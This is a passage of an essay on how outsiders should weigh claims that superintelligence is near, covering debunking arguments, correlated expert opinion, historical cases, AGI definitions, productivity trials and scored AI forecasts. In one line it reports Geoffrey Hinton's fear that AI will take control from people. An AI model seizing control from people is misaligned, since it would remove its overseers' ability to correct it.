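Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, describe it as confusing how people discovered an idea with what justifies it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but the evidence for the ring came from chemistry. Similarly, the popularity of superintelligence with science fiction writers doesn't refute the idea.

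Worsnip argues in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* that questions about a believer's motives are legitimate. Some people use the phrase "genetic fallacy" too freely, to rule out all such questions. If a billionaire concludes that all income tax is theft, the convenience of that conclusion is some evidence that he reasoned badly, even if he is sincere and his arguments are clever, but it isn't evidence that income tax is just.

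### Testing the premises

Selection, incentives and group pressure cause some of the belief at AI companies, but nobody has measured how much. A cause that has nothing to do with whether a belief is true doesn't always count against the belief. Worsnip discusses an example from the philosopher Roger White, who would not believe that David Hume was born in 1711 if he had never studied philosophy. White's choice of career has no bearing on when Hume was born, but it led him to good evidence of the date. Similarly, an engineer may have joined OpenAI because a friend worked there, and then seen what its unreleased models could do.

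Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, adds that people who look for biases in their opponents often forget to look for anything that might counteract those biases. A father is normally a poor judge of his son's performance at a music contest, but he may be a better one if he judges contests for a living and has trained himself not to favour his own students. Insiders' early access to models might offset their biases in the same way, though only on questions that the models help to answer.

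The premise that insiders would hold the belief whether or not it was true needs more care, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and so can't cause anyone to believe in it. Tomorrow's rain doesn't cause today's forecast either, but the forecast is still informative because falling air pressure causes both. Korman calls this a third-factor explanation. For AI, the third factor is how good today's models are and how fast they are improving, which affects both what will happen and what insiders expect. The premise is therefore true only if insiders would be just as confident had the models turned out much worse.

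This is plausible for some of them. Shane Legg and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, when there was almost no visible evidence for the belief. But in 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even further, and that he no longer did. He changed his mind largely because of how well recent models performed. When some believers respond to evidence and others hardly do, their shared belief is still evidence, though weaker than the number of believers suggests.

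The argument also applies only to insiders. The philosopher Dan Williams, who is sceptical that superintelligence is imminent, points out that AI pioneers outside the companies and people with impressive forecasting records take the idea seriously. Williams (2026) adds in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the case rests on arguments and measured trends, which anyone can examine without trusting a company. Share options can't explain why a retired professor is worried. Friendship and reputation might, but a critic would have to show that separately.

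### What a predictable statement is worth

A weaker version of the debunking argument survives all this. Even if insiders' belief depends partly on the evidence, they may be almost as likely to say that superintelligence is near when it isn't. Bayes' rule shows how much difference that makes:

odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if true / chance of the statement if false)

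Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2035, and the chief scientist of an AI company then says it will arrive by that date. Suppose also that there is a 95% chance she would say so if it were true, and still an 85% chance if it were false, because of her job, friends and shares. Her statement should then raise the reader's estimate to only about 22%.

Now suppose she says that superintelligence will *not* arrive by 2035. She had a 5% chance of saying this if it will arrive and a 15% chance if it won't, so the reader's estimate should fall from 20% to about 8%. Because of her bias, her doubts are much better evidence than her confidence, which should barely change the estimate.

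For this reason, the most informative parts of a company's publications are often those that go against its interests. In Anthropic's test of research judgement, for example, the footnote about models losing to researchers who had chosen well deserves more trust than the main result, because Anthropic had less reason to include it.

But it isn't always clear what serves a company's interests. Readers who disagree about whether extinction warnings help sell AI will also disagree about how surprising it is when a company gives one, and so about how much it should persuade them.

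### The symmetry objection

Sceptics' views have causes too. Some academic departments reward doubt, experts hate to see a machine do what they said it couldn't, and it is comforting to think the future will be much like the past. These causes would produce disbelief whether or not superintelligence was near. If such causes make insiders' belief worthless, they make sceptics' disbelief worthless too.

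In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng says that incentives for "doomsaying" explain why people who know a lot about AI fear human extinction. But Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, so he has an incentive to think that AI is safe. He may be right about the danger, but his argument about incentives is no reason to trust him over the people he criticises.

Ballantyne warns that an accusation of bias can "explode in our hands" if the same bias also affects the accuser. People rarely notice their own bias because they judge others by what they do but themselves by looking inward, and a biased thought feels just like an unbiased one. In a 1977 survey that Ballantyne cites, 94% of college teachers rated their own work as above average.

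Going over the evidence again may not expose faulty reasoning. Ballantyne borrows the example of a pilot who knows that thin air can impair her reasoning without her noticing. She can't reassure herself by redoing her fuel calculation, because the same impairment could affect the second attempt, so she needs an oxygen gauge. Worsnip makes a similar point about motivated reasoning, which can distort the second look as easily as the first. An insider or a sceptic who rereads the arguments and still finds them convincing has learned very little. Writing down forecasts for someone else to score is a more independent check.

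People in the position of the philosopher G. A. Cohen should worry most about where their beliefs came from. In 1961 Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between statements that are true by definition and statements that are true because of how the world is, while those from Harvard mostly rejected it. Both groups knew the same arguments. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) argues that Cohen had good reason to be less confident, because he thought the two universities were equally good and had no independent reason to think that his own was right. He couldn't simply reply that the distinction was sound and that he was lucky to have gone to Oxford.

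A young researcher with job offers from Anthropic and a university is in much the same position. If she thinks the two jobs would teach her equally well where AI is heading but leave her with different opinions, she should distrust whichever opinion she ends up with. If she has independent reason to think Anthropic would show her better evidence, she can keep more of her confidence after working there. "Anthropic is right about superintelligence" doesn't count as an independent reason, and neither does "the professors are right" if she chooses the university.

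Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that some of these worries disappear if the same evidence can support more than one reasonable opinion. The evidence of 2026 might allow a careful person to put the chance of superintelligence by 2035 at either 10% or 40%, in which case the insider and the sceptic could both be rational. But this does little to help an outsider, who still has to decide what to think.

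The symmetry objection is right that neither side can win by psychoanalysing the other, but it doesn't follow that the two sides cancel out and leave a 50% chance. A reader who ignored everyone's opinion would still have the published evidence, which might justify a different estimate, such as 15%.

The opinions are also unlikely to cancel exactly. Suppose insiders' belief should multiply a reader's odds by 1.5, and sceptics' disbelief should divide them by 1.2. An estimate of 15% would then rise to 18%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the side that is better informed or less biased should still have some influence.

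Points on which the two sides agree deserve the most weight, because their motives push them in opposite directions. Williams thinks even the best sceptical arguments show at most that progress will be slower and more uneven than believers expect, and that they don't challenge its direction. He also thinks none he knows of is conclusive. The two sides could still make the same mistake, for instance by relying on the same flawed tests, but incentives can't easily explain their agreement.

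### Judging experts who disagree

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) notes that trying to settle the question directly is extremely unpromising, because the layperson lacks the experts' training. Goldman therefore identifies five sources of evidence about the experts themselves.

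| Source of evidence | Insiders | Critics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their arguments, and their replies to each other | Some describe a mechanism and admit its gaps, but much of their evidence is secret | Some identify the gaps, but others repeat objections that newer models have answered |
| Whether other experts agree | Many do, but they share employers and friends | Many do, but they share departments and reading |
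| What third parties think of them | Demanding employers hired them, and some have won major prizes | Universities appointed them, and some have won major prizes |
| Interests and biases | Shares, status and a sense of purpose | Pride, reputation and an audience that likes doubt |
| Track record | Anyone can check it for past models, but not for superintelligence | The same |

Laypeople can learn something from an argument they can't fully follow. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are much weaker signs, since people can practise them. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic handle objections better than Altman does, because they bring up the main ones to their own view and he mostly doesn't. Likewise, a critic who explains what the models of 2026 still can't do deserves more attention than one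 who says that LLMs only repeat their training data.

Credentials do little to show who is right. Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton fears AI will take control from people, while LeCun thinks LLMs are a dead end.

A layperson can learn more from experts' interests. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the papers funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias is harder to detect when it affects a whole field, because the colleagues who confirm an expert's opinion share it. Goldman's example is a field that exaggerates its results to win funding. AI companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate, but so do academics who compete with them for public money.

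Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Only an astronomer can tell you today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and check. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things must know something. Similarly, few people in 2024 could judge whether AI would soon write most of a company's code, but by 2026 the company's engineers could see for themselves. Forecasts about superintelligence itself can't be checked until it arrives or fails to, so for now a track record can show only who understands the steps towards it.

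### How much 1,100 signatures weigh

More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers had signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the day it appeared, endorsing its claim that their companies may be close to automating AI research. Goldman shows why their signatures could provide much less evidence than 1,100 independent judgments would. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond what he has already said.

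A follower's agreement can be worthless as evidence even if he doesn't always agree. Suppose Grace says that AI research will soon be automated, and she is twice as likely to say so if it is true than if it is false. Henry agrees with her. If he would agree 80% of the time whether or not she was right, his agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, so it adds no evidence. If he checks her reasons, and would agree 90% of the time when she is right but only 60% when she is wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Her claim and his agreement together then multiply the odds by 2 × 1.5 = 3. Henry's agreement can be evidence even though he got the idea from Grace, as long as he would have been less likely to agree if she were wrong.

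Statisticians have a simple formula for larger groups. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means that their errors are unconnected and 1 means that they make exactly the same ones. The average opinion of n people is then about as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. If ρ is 0.3, 1,100 signatories count as about 3 independent people. If ρ is 0.05, they count as about 20. Ten times as many signatures would hardly change either figure, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ. Averaging removes the mistakes that are peculiar to each person, but not the ones they share.

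The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Everyone gives a numerical estimate, and the reader takes a simple average.
- Everyone is equally accurate.
- Every pair of people has the same correlation.
- The group as a whole doesn't lean in one direction. If everyone's forecast is ten years too early for the same reason, the average will be too, and the formula ignores this.

The signatories endorsed a statement and didn't give estimates, so the formula is only a rough guide to the letter. Nobody has measured ρ for them, though researchers could estimate it by scoring many forecasts from the same employees. ρ must be the correlation between their *errors*, because agreement is no reason for suspicion when people agree because they are all right, as astronomers do about the next eclipse.

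The formula also applies to critics. If 300 professors doubt the companies and their errors correlate at 0.1, they count as about 10 independent people. For both believers and critics, finding a few people who reached their opinion in a different way is much more useful than finding another thousand colleagues. At ρ = 0.3, three experts whose errors were unrelated to anyone else's would add nearly as much evidence as all 1,100 signatories.

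### N-rays, cold fusion and the chain reaction

Specialists have believed surprising things before, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly, while many others doubted them.

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation that he called N-rays. He thought he could detect them by watching a faint light become very slightly brighter. N-rays don't exist, but about a hundred scientists, most of them French, went on to report them in some 300 papers. Leading physicists in Britain and Germany couldn't see them. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory. In the dark, he secretly removed a prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum, and the observers went on reporting the spectrum.

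In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Their evidence was that the jar gave off more heat than they could explain by chemistry. Several laboratories announced supporting results, but Georgia Tech withdrew its own within days, after discovering that its neutron detector was reacting to heat. Physicists pointed out that one watt of ordinary fusion of this kind would release nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone working beside the jar. Most scientists had given up on the idea by the end of the year, but a small group of believers still holds its own conferences.

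The idea of a nuclear chain reaction began with even less evidence. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to London, read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way to do it. If an atom hit by one neutron released two, those could hit two more atoms, and so on. He applied for a patent in 1934.

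A debunking argument against Szilard would have been easy to write. He had recently read an H. G. Wells novel about atomic bombs, he wanted to save the world, and he owned the patent. He didn't know which element would work, and his experiments failed. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, that it didn't need to maintain the patent. He didn't know that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had just found that neutrons could split uranium.

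A chain reaction grows only if the neutrons from each splitting atom cause, on average, more than one other atom to split. By April 1939, teams in Paris and New York had estimated that each splitting uranium atom releases between two and four neutrons. The modern figure is about 2.5. This made a chain reaction possible but not certain, since some neutrons escape or are absorbed without splitting an atom. Many officials and some eminent physicists still doubted that anyone could build a bomb, and the American government's first grant for the work was only $6,000. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942.

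The believers' credentials, number and sincerity would not have helped anyone tell these cases apart. Blondlot and Fleischmann were distinguished scientists, and far more people reported N-rays than believed in a nuclear chain reaction in 1934. Money would not have helped much either, since Utah put $5 million into cold fusion and Szilard had a patent on the chain reaction.

Checks by people who didn't share a belief did help show whether it was true. Doubters couldn't see N-rays, and the evidence for cold fusion got weaker as other laboratories measured more carefully. In early 1939, by contrast, physicists on both sides of the Atlantic confirmed within weeks that uranium atoms split, using instruments that gave the same reading whatever the observer hoped for. Physicists also found the neutrons expected from fission, whereas those expected from cold fusion in Utah did not turn up.

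These cases also show that someone can be right without being credible. Outsiders had little reason to believe Szilard in 1934 but plenty by the spring of 1939, though his motives had hardly changed. Three famous cases can't show how often specialists are right, and hindsight makes it easier to see what mattered.

Outsiders with access to today's models can test much of what insiders say about them, just as other physicists could test the claim that uranium splits. The claim that these models will lead to superintelligence is more like the claim that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, before anyone had measured how many neutrons each split releases. An intelligence explosion similarly requires each improvement to lead to enough further improvement to keep the process growing, but researchers' estimates of how much further improvement to expect are still far rougher than physicists' estimates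 of the neutron count were in 1939.

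## Tests for a credible claim, and the record of past forecasts

Tests of credibility can't show whether superintelligence is coming, only how much reason an outsider currently has to believe someone who says so.

### Six tests

A claim about superintelligence deserves more belief the more of these tests it passes:

1. It has definite content, so people who disagree now could agree later on whether it came true.
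2. It names a mechanism whose steps outsiders can check one at a time.
3. Someone without a stake in the answer has measured whatever is measurable.
4. The people who make it have said what would change their minds.
5. They have made earlier forecasts, and someone has scored them.
6. It deals with the known bottlenecks.

Without definite content the rest of the list is useless, because nobody can measure or score a claim that fits every outcome.

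If a claim explains how the predicted result would come about, people can test parts of it before its deadline, as physicists did when they measured the neutrons released by splitting uranium. Listing the steps also shows how much has to go right. If a plan has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole plan has about a 33% chance.

Outside measurement protects against honest mistakes as well as lies. Blondlot sincerely believed in his N-rays, which did not exist. People who say in advance what evidence would count against their claim will find it harder to explain that evidence away later, and a scored record of their past forecasts shows whether their confidence has been justified before.

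Amdahl's law implies that the slowest stage of a job limits the whole job. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive, but output rose by less. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) also reports that developers with AI tools write much more code, but that their releases of new software don't rise as much.

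Szilard's claim failed most of these tests in 1934 even though it was true, and a false claim can pass several. Williams also points out that people who expect superintelligence within years are predicting the largest and fastest transformation in human history. Such a claim has a low initial probability, so it needs unusually good evidence.

### A slogan and a forecast

Company claims can differ in how well they meet these tests. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "in sight". In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

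| Test | Zuckerberg | Clark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definite content | No event, date or probability | All three, though people may argue about "fully" |
| Checkable mechanism | Says Meta has seen "glimpses" of AI improving itself, but not how | Yes, with separate measurements of engineering and research judgement |
| Outside measurement | None offered | Some, but Anthropic controls what outsiders may publish |
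| What would change his mind | Doesn't say | Partly: he has described a future in which progress stalls |
| Scored record | No systematic one | No systematic one |
| Bottlenecks | Not mentioned | Discusses code review and the choice of what to research |

Some of Clark's entries come from *When AI builds itself*, a long essay he wrote with Marina Favaro, so he had more room than Zuckerberg did in a short letter. But Zuckerberg runs Meta and could have published something longer.

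Even Clark's claim does only moderately well on the test of outside measurement. METR (2026) disclosed that it took no payment for its pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, but that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed it off. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

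Readers will know by the end of 2028 whether the event Clark forecast has happened, but judging how good a forecaster he is takes many forecasts, not one. Suppose a critic gives the event a 20% chance, while Clark gives it 60%. If it happens, a reader should triple the odds that Clark understands the subject better than the critic. If it doesn't, the reader should halve those odds, because Clark gave that outcome 40% and the critic gave it 80%.

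### What would count as AGI

Definite content is the hardest test to pass, even for people who try. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated AI systems separately on how well they perform and on how wide a range of tasks they cover. Performance had five levels:

- **Emerging:** equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better
- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult
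- **Expert:** in the top 10% of skilled adults
- **Virtuoso:** in the top 1%
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone

Morris and colleagues rated the best chess programs as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only emerging. They defined superintelligence as AI that is both superhuman and general. The scale cleared up a lot of confusion, but they deliberately didn't specify which tasks to test.

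Dan Hendrycks and about thirty co-authors wrote the exam two years later. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, including reading and writing, mathematics, working memory and vision, which come from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and count for 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The co-authors' agreement on a definition is itself an achievement, since they include both Yoshua Bengio, who thinks AI may soon be dangerous, and Gary Marcus, who thinks LLMs are badly overrated.

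The total can mislead, though, as the paper acknowledges. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, but a model with that same zero and full marks for everything else would score 90%. Such a model could do an accountant's work brilliantly but would forget each client overnight. GPT-5 also got full marks for mathematics, although later models have proved theorems far beyond its ability. The scale stops at the level of an educated adult, so it can show when AGI has arrived but not how far AI has gone past it.

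By late 2026 people still hadn't settled on a test. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The research group Epoch AI tried something more practical and gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

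### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft had a stronger reason than academics to define AGI, because for years a lot of money depended on the definition. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would therefore end when AGI arrived, so someone had to decide when it had.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording over seven years. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which was too loose for a contract. The reported $100 billion profit test, from a 2023 agreement, seemed more exact but still required a judgement, because it depended on whether OpenAI had built systems *able* to generate those profits, not on whether it had earned them.

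Until October 2025 that judgement belonged to OpenAI alone, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*. Then the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI (2025) listed what would follow if the panel did:

- OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.
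- Microsoft's cloud would lose its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers.

OpenAI would have gained from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so a panel was a sensible idea. The announcement did not name the panel's members or the test they would apply.

The panel never had to decide. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the definition and the process still stood, but on 27 April they amended the agreement again. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

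The two companies tried a description, a sum of money and a panel of experts as triggers before settling on dates. They said they wanted simplicity and certainty, though they may also have had commercial reasons unrelated to definitions. Still, of these triggers, only a date needs no interpretation. If two companies with excellent lawyers preferred not to rely on a declaration of AGI, investors and voters shouldn't rely on one either.

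### What programmers thought AI did for them

Even people who use AI every day can misjudge its effect on their work. In the first half of 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomised trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

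Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Economists and machine learning researchers were even further off, having predicted time savings of 39% and 38%.

Becker and colleagues had the programmers define each task before the coin toss. Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can raise those numbers by writing wordier code or splitting one job into three.

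The finding was narrow even then. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, only 44% had used Cursor before, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warned that the result didn't show that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models wouldn't help. The size of the effect was also uncertain because the study had so few participants. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, estimated that if such effects vary as much as they do in medical and economic trials, repeat studies could find that tasks take anywhere from less than half as long to almost three times as long with AI.

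METR's later results point towards a speed-up. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers in 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect.

METR thinks the true speed-up was larger, because programmers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30 to 50% of those who joined left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with it and twenty without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if she leaves out the tenth task, the trial shows no saving.

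Surveys avoid this problem but again rely on workers' own estimates. Early in 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, compared with 3 times for speed. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower answers than any other group. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could look at the published work of two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

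In November 2026, METR tried a study design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make an AI training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 made as much progress in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, and it compared only the two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

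The 2025 trial is therefore out of date as a measurement of AI, but it still shows that people's own reports of how much AI helps them can be unreliable. The programmers had just done the work themselves, yet they were wrong about whether AI had helped at all. An engineer at OpenAI who says that AI has doubled her output may be right, but her impression alone can't establish it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the effect is also getting harder to measure.

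### Forecasts by optimists

AI's founders had a poor forecasting record. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do", a deadline that passed more than four decades ago. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky insisted that the magazine had misquoted him, so he may not have made that forecast.

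These men knew more about AI than almost anyone alive and were still wrong, which is a good reason not to accept a date on authority. We can infer less from their record about today's forecasters, who have decades of measured trends to work from, while Simon had a few small programs.

A company forecast from March 2025 is a fairer test. Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant, but if he meant the world's, he was clearly wrong. In February 2026, five months after the six-month deadline, Claude Code had written roughly 4% of the changes that programmers saved on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, according to METR. Other AI tools wrote some of the rest, and people don't always credit them, but the total can't have been close to 90%.

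If Amodei meant Anthropic's own code, his forecast was much more accurate. In October 2025 he said it had already come true there. Anthropic later gave a figure of more than 80% for May 2026, which suggests either that he claimed success too early or that the company measures the share in more than one way. Claude's share was in the low single digits in early 2025, so a forecast of no change would have been much further off than his. He was right about the direction and rough size of the change, but he expected it too soon and didn't say whose code he meant.

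The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of the share of work it does. Compilers, which translate programmers' instructions into machine code, have produced nearly all of that code for decades without replacing programmers.

Other optimists made forecasts that are still open. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. With 18 months left, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marked this undecided, because nobody had shown AI doing research from start to finish on its own. It also found that AI revenue was $60 billion a year on the most generous count, well below the figure of about $100 billion he had sketched. Anthropic's revenue alone reached an annual rate of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so his revenue forecast may have been off by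 months rather than years.

### Forecasts by doubters

Doubters have made large mistakes too. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares this with three other AI results from the tournament, all on standard tests of language models.

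| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the olympiad, superforecasters scored

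(1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

and the specialists about 0.84. These are terrible scores, but events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so one of them proves little. Four surprises in the same direction look much worse. They aren't four separate mistakes, though, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have missed all four.

These forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers.

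Forecasters continued to underestimate AI after the tournament. In late 2025 the median expert on a forecasting panel expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader of that report pointed out that 33% meant five of the 15 problems, so luck may have helped.

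Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of forecasts for 2025. Respondents overestimated AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, predicting 88% when the best model got 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue by about half.

Many sceptical claims escape scoring because they are as vague as "in sight". In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Nobody can say exactly what would have refuted the title. Two months later he did much better. He offered Elon Musk a bet of $100,000 that by 2029 AI would fail at least three of five tasks:

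- follow a film and say accurately what is going on
- do the same for a novel
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of faultless code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus may well lose, particularly since computers now check so many AI-written proofs. But he named the evidence that would count against him, which few people on either side have done, and Musk didn't take the bet.

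Publishing a scored record is also uncommon. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A hit rate of 48% would be excellent for predictions that most people thought unlikely, and poor for safe ones. The report didn't attach probabilities to its predictions, so readers can't tell how good that rate is.

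### One forecaster, two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo has the best-known forecasting record among people who expect superintelligence soon. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI's future. He foresaw training runs costing $100 million, US export controls on AI chips, and models that do better when they reason step by step. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says someone who missed the publication date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years to 2025. He was sometimes too cautious. He expected AI to match experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta had a system playing at about that level in 2022.

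People know about this scenario partly because it proved accurate. If a hundred people had written one, each with a 2% chance of looking this accurate, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, is a better test because it was famous before anyone knew how accurate it would be. In it, AI takes over all programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

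Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the developments they had described were on schedule.

| Forecast for 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
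| OpenAI is worth $500 billion by June | Reached by October |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead | 0–2 months |
| AI speeds up AI software research | Yes, but by less than predicted |

If everything continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the dates would slip in proportion. In the scenario, the period from automated programming to superintelligence starts 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or December 2027 to July 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030.

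People who grade their own forecasts may be too generous. The 65% depends on how the forecasts are grouped, and averaging them one by one gives 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the lower figure because nearly half of the individual forecasts were about computing power. Progress on time horizons was on pace with their model but well behind the graph they had published, which contained an error. They reported both comparisons. Outsiders who had expected slower progress were fairly impressed. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had found the scenario far-fetched in 2025, but a year later one of its forecasters thought many of the specific predictions were "scarily close to our reality".

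The group also does well on willingness to revise its forecasts. During 2025 its members moved their dates later, and in early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier. According to the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, they announced the second change with the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In February 2026 they listed the evidence they would watch, including company revenue and how much AI speeds up research. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used both measures to revise the forecast.

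### From capabilities to superintelligence

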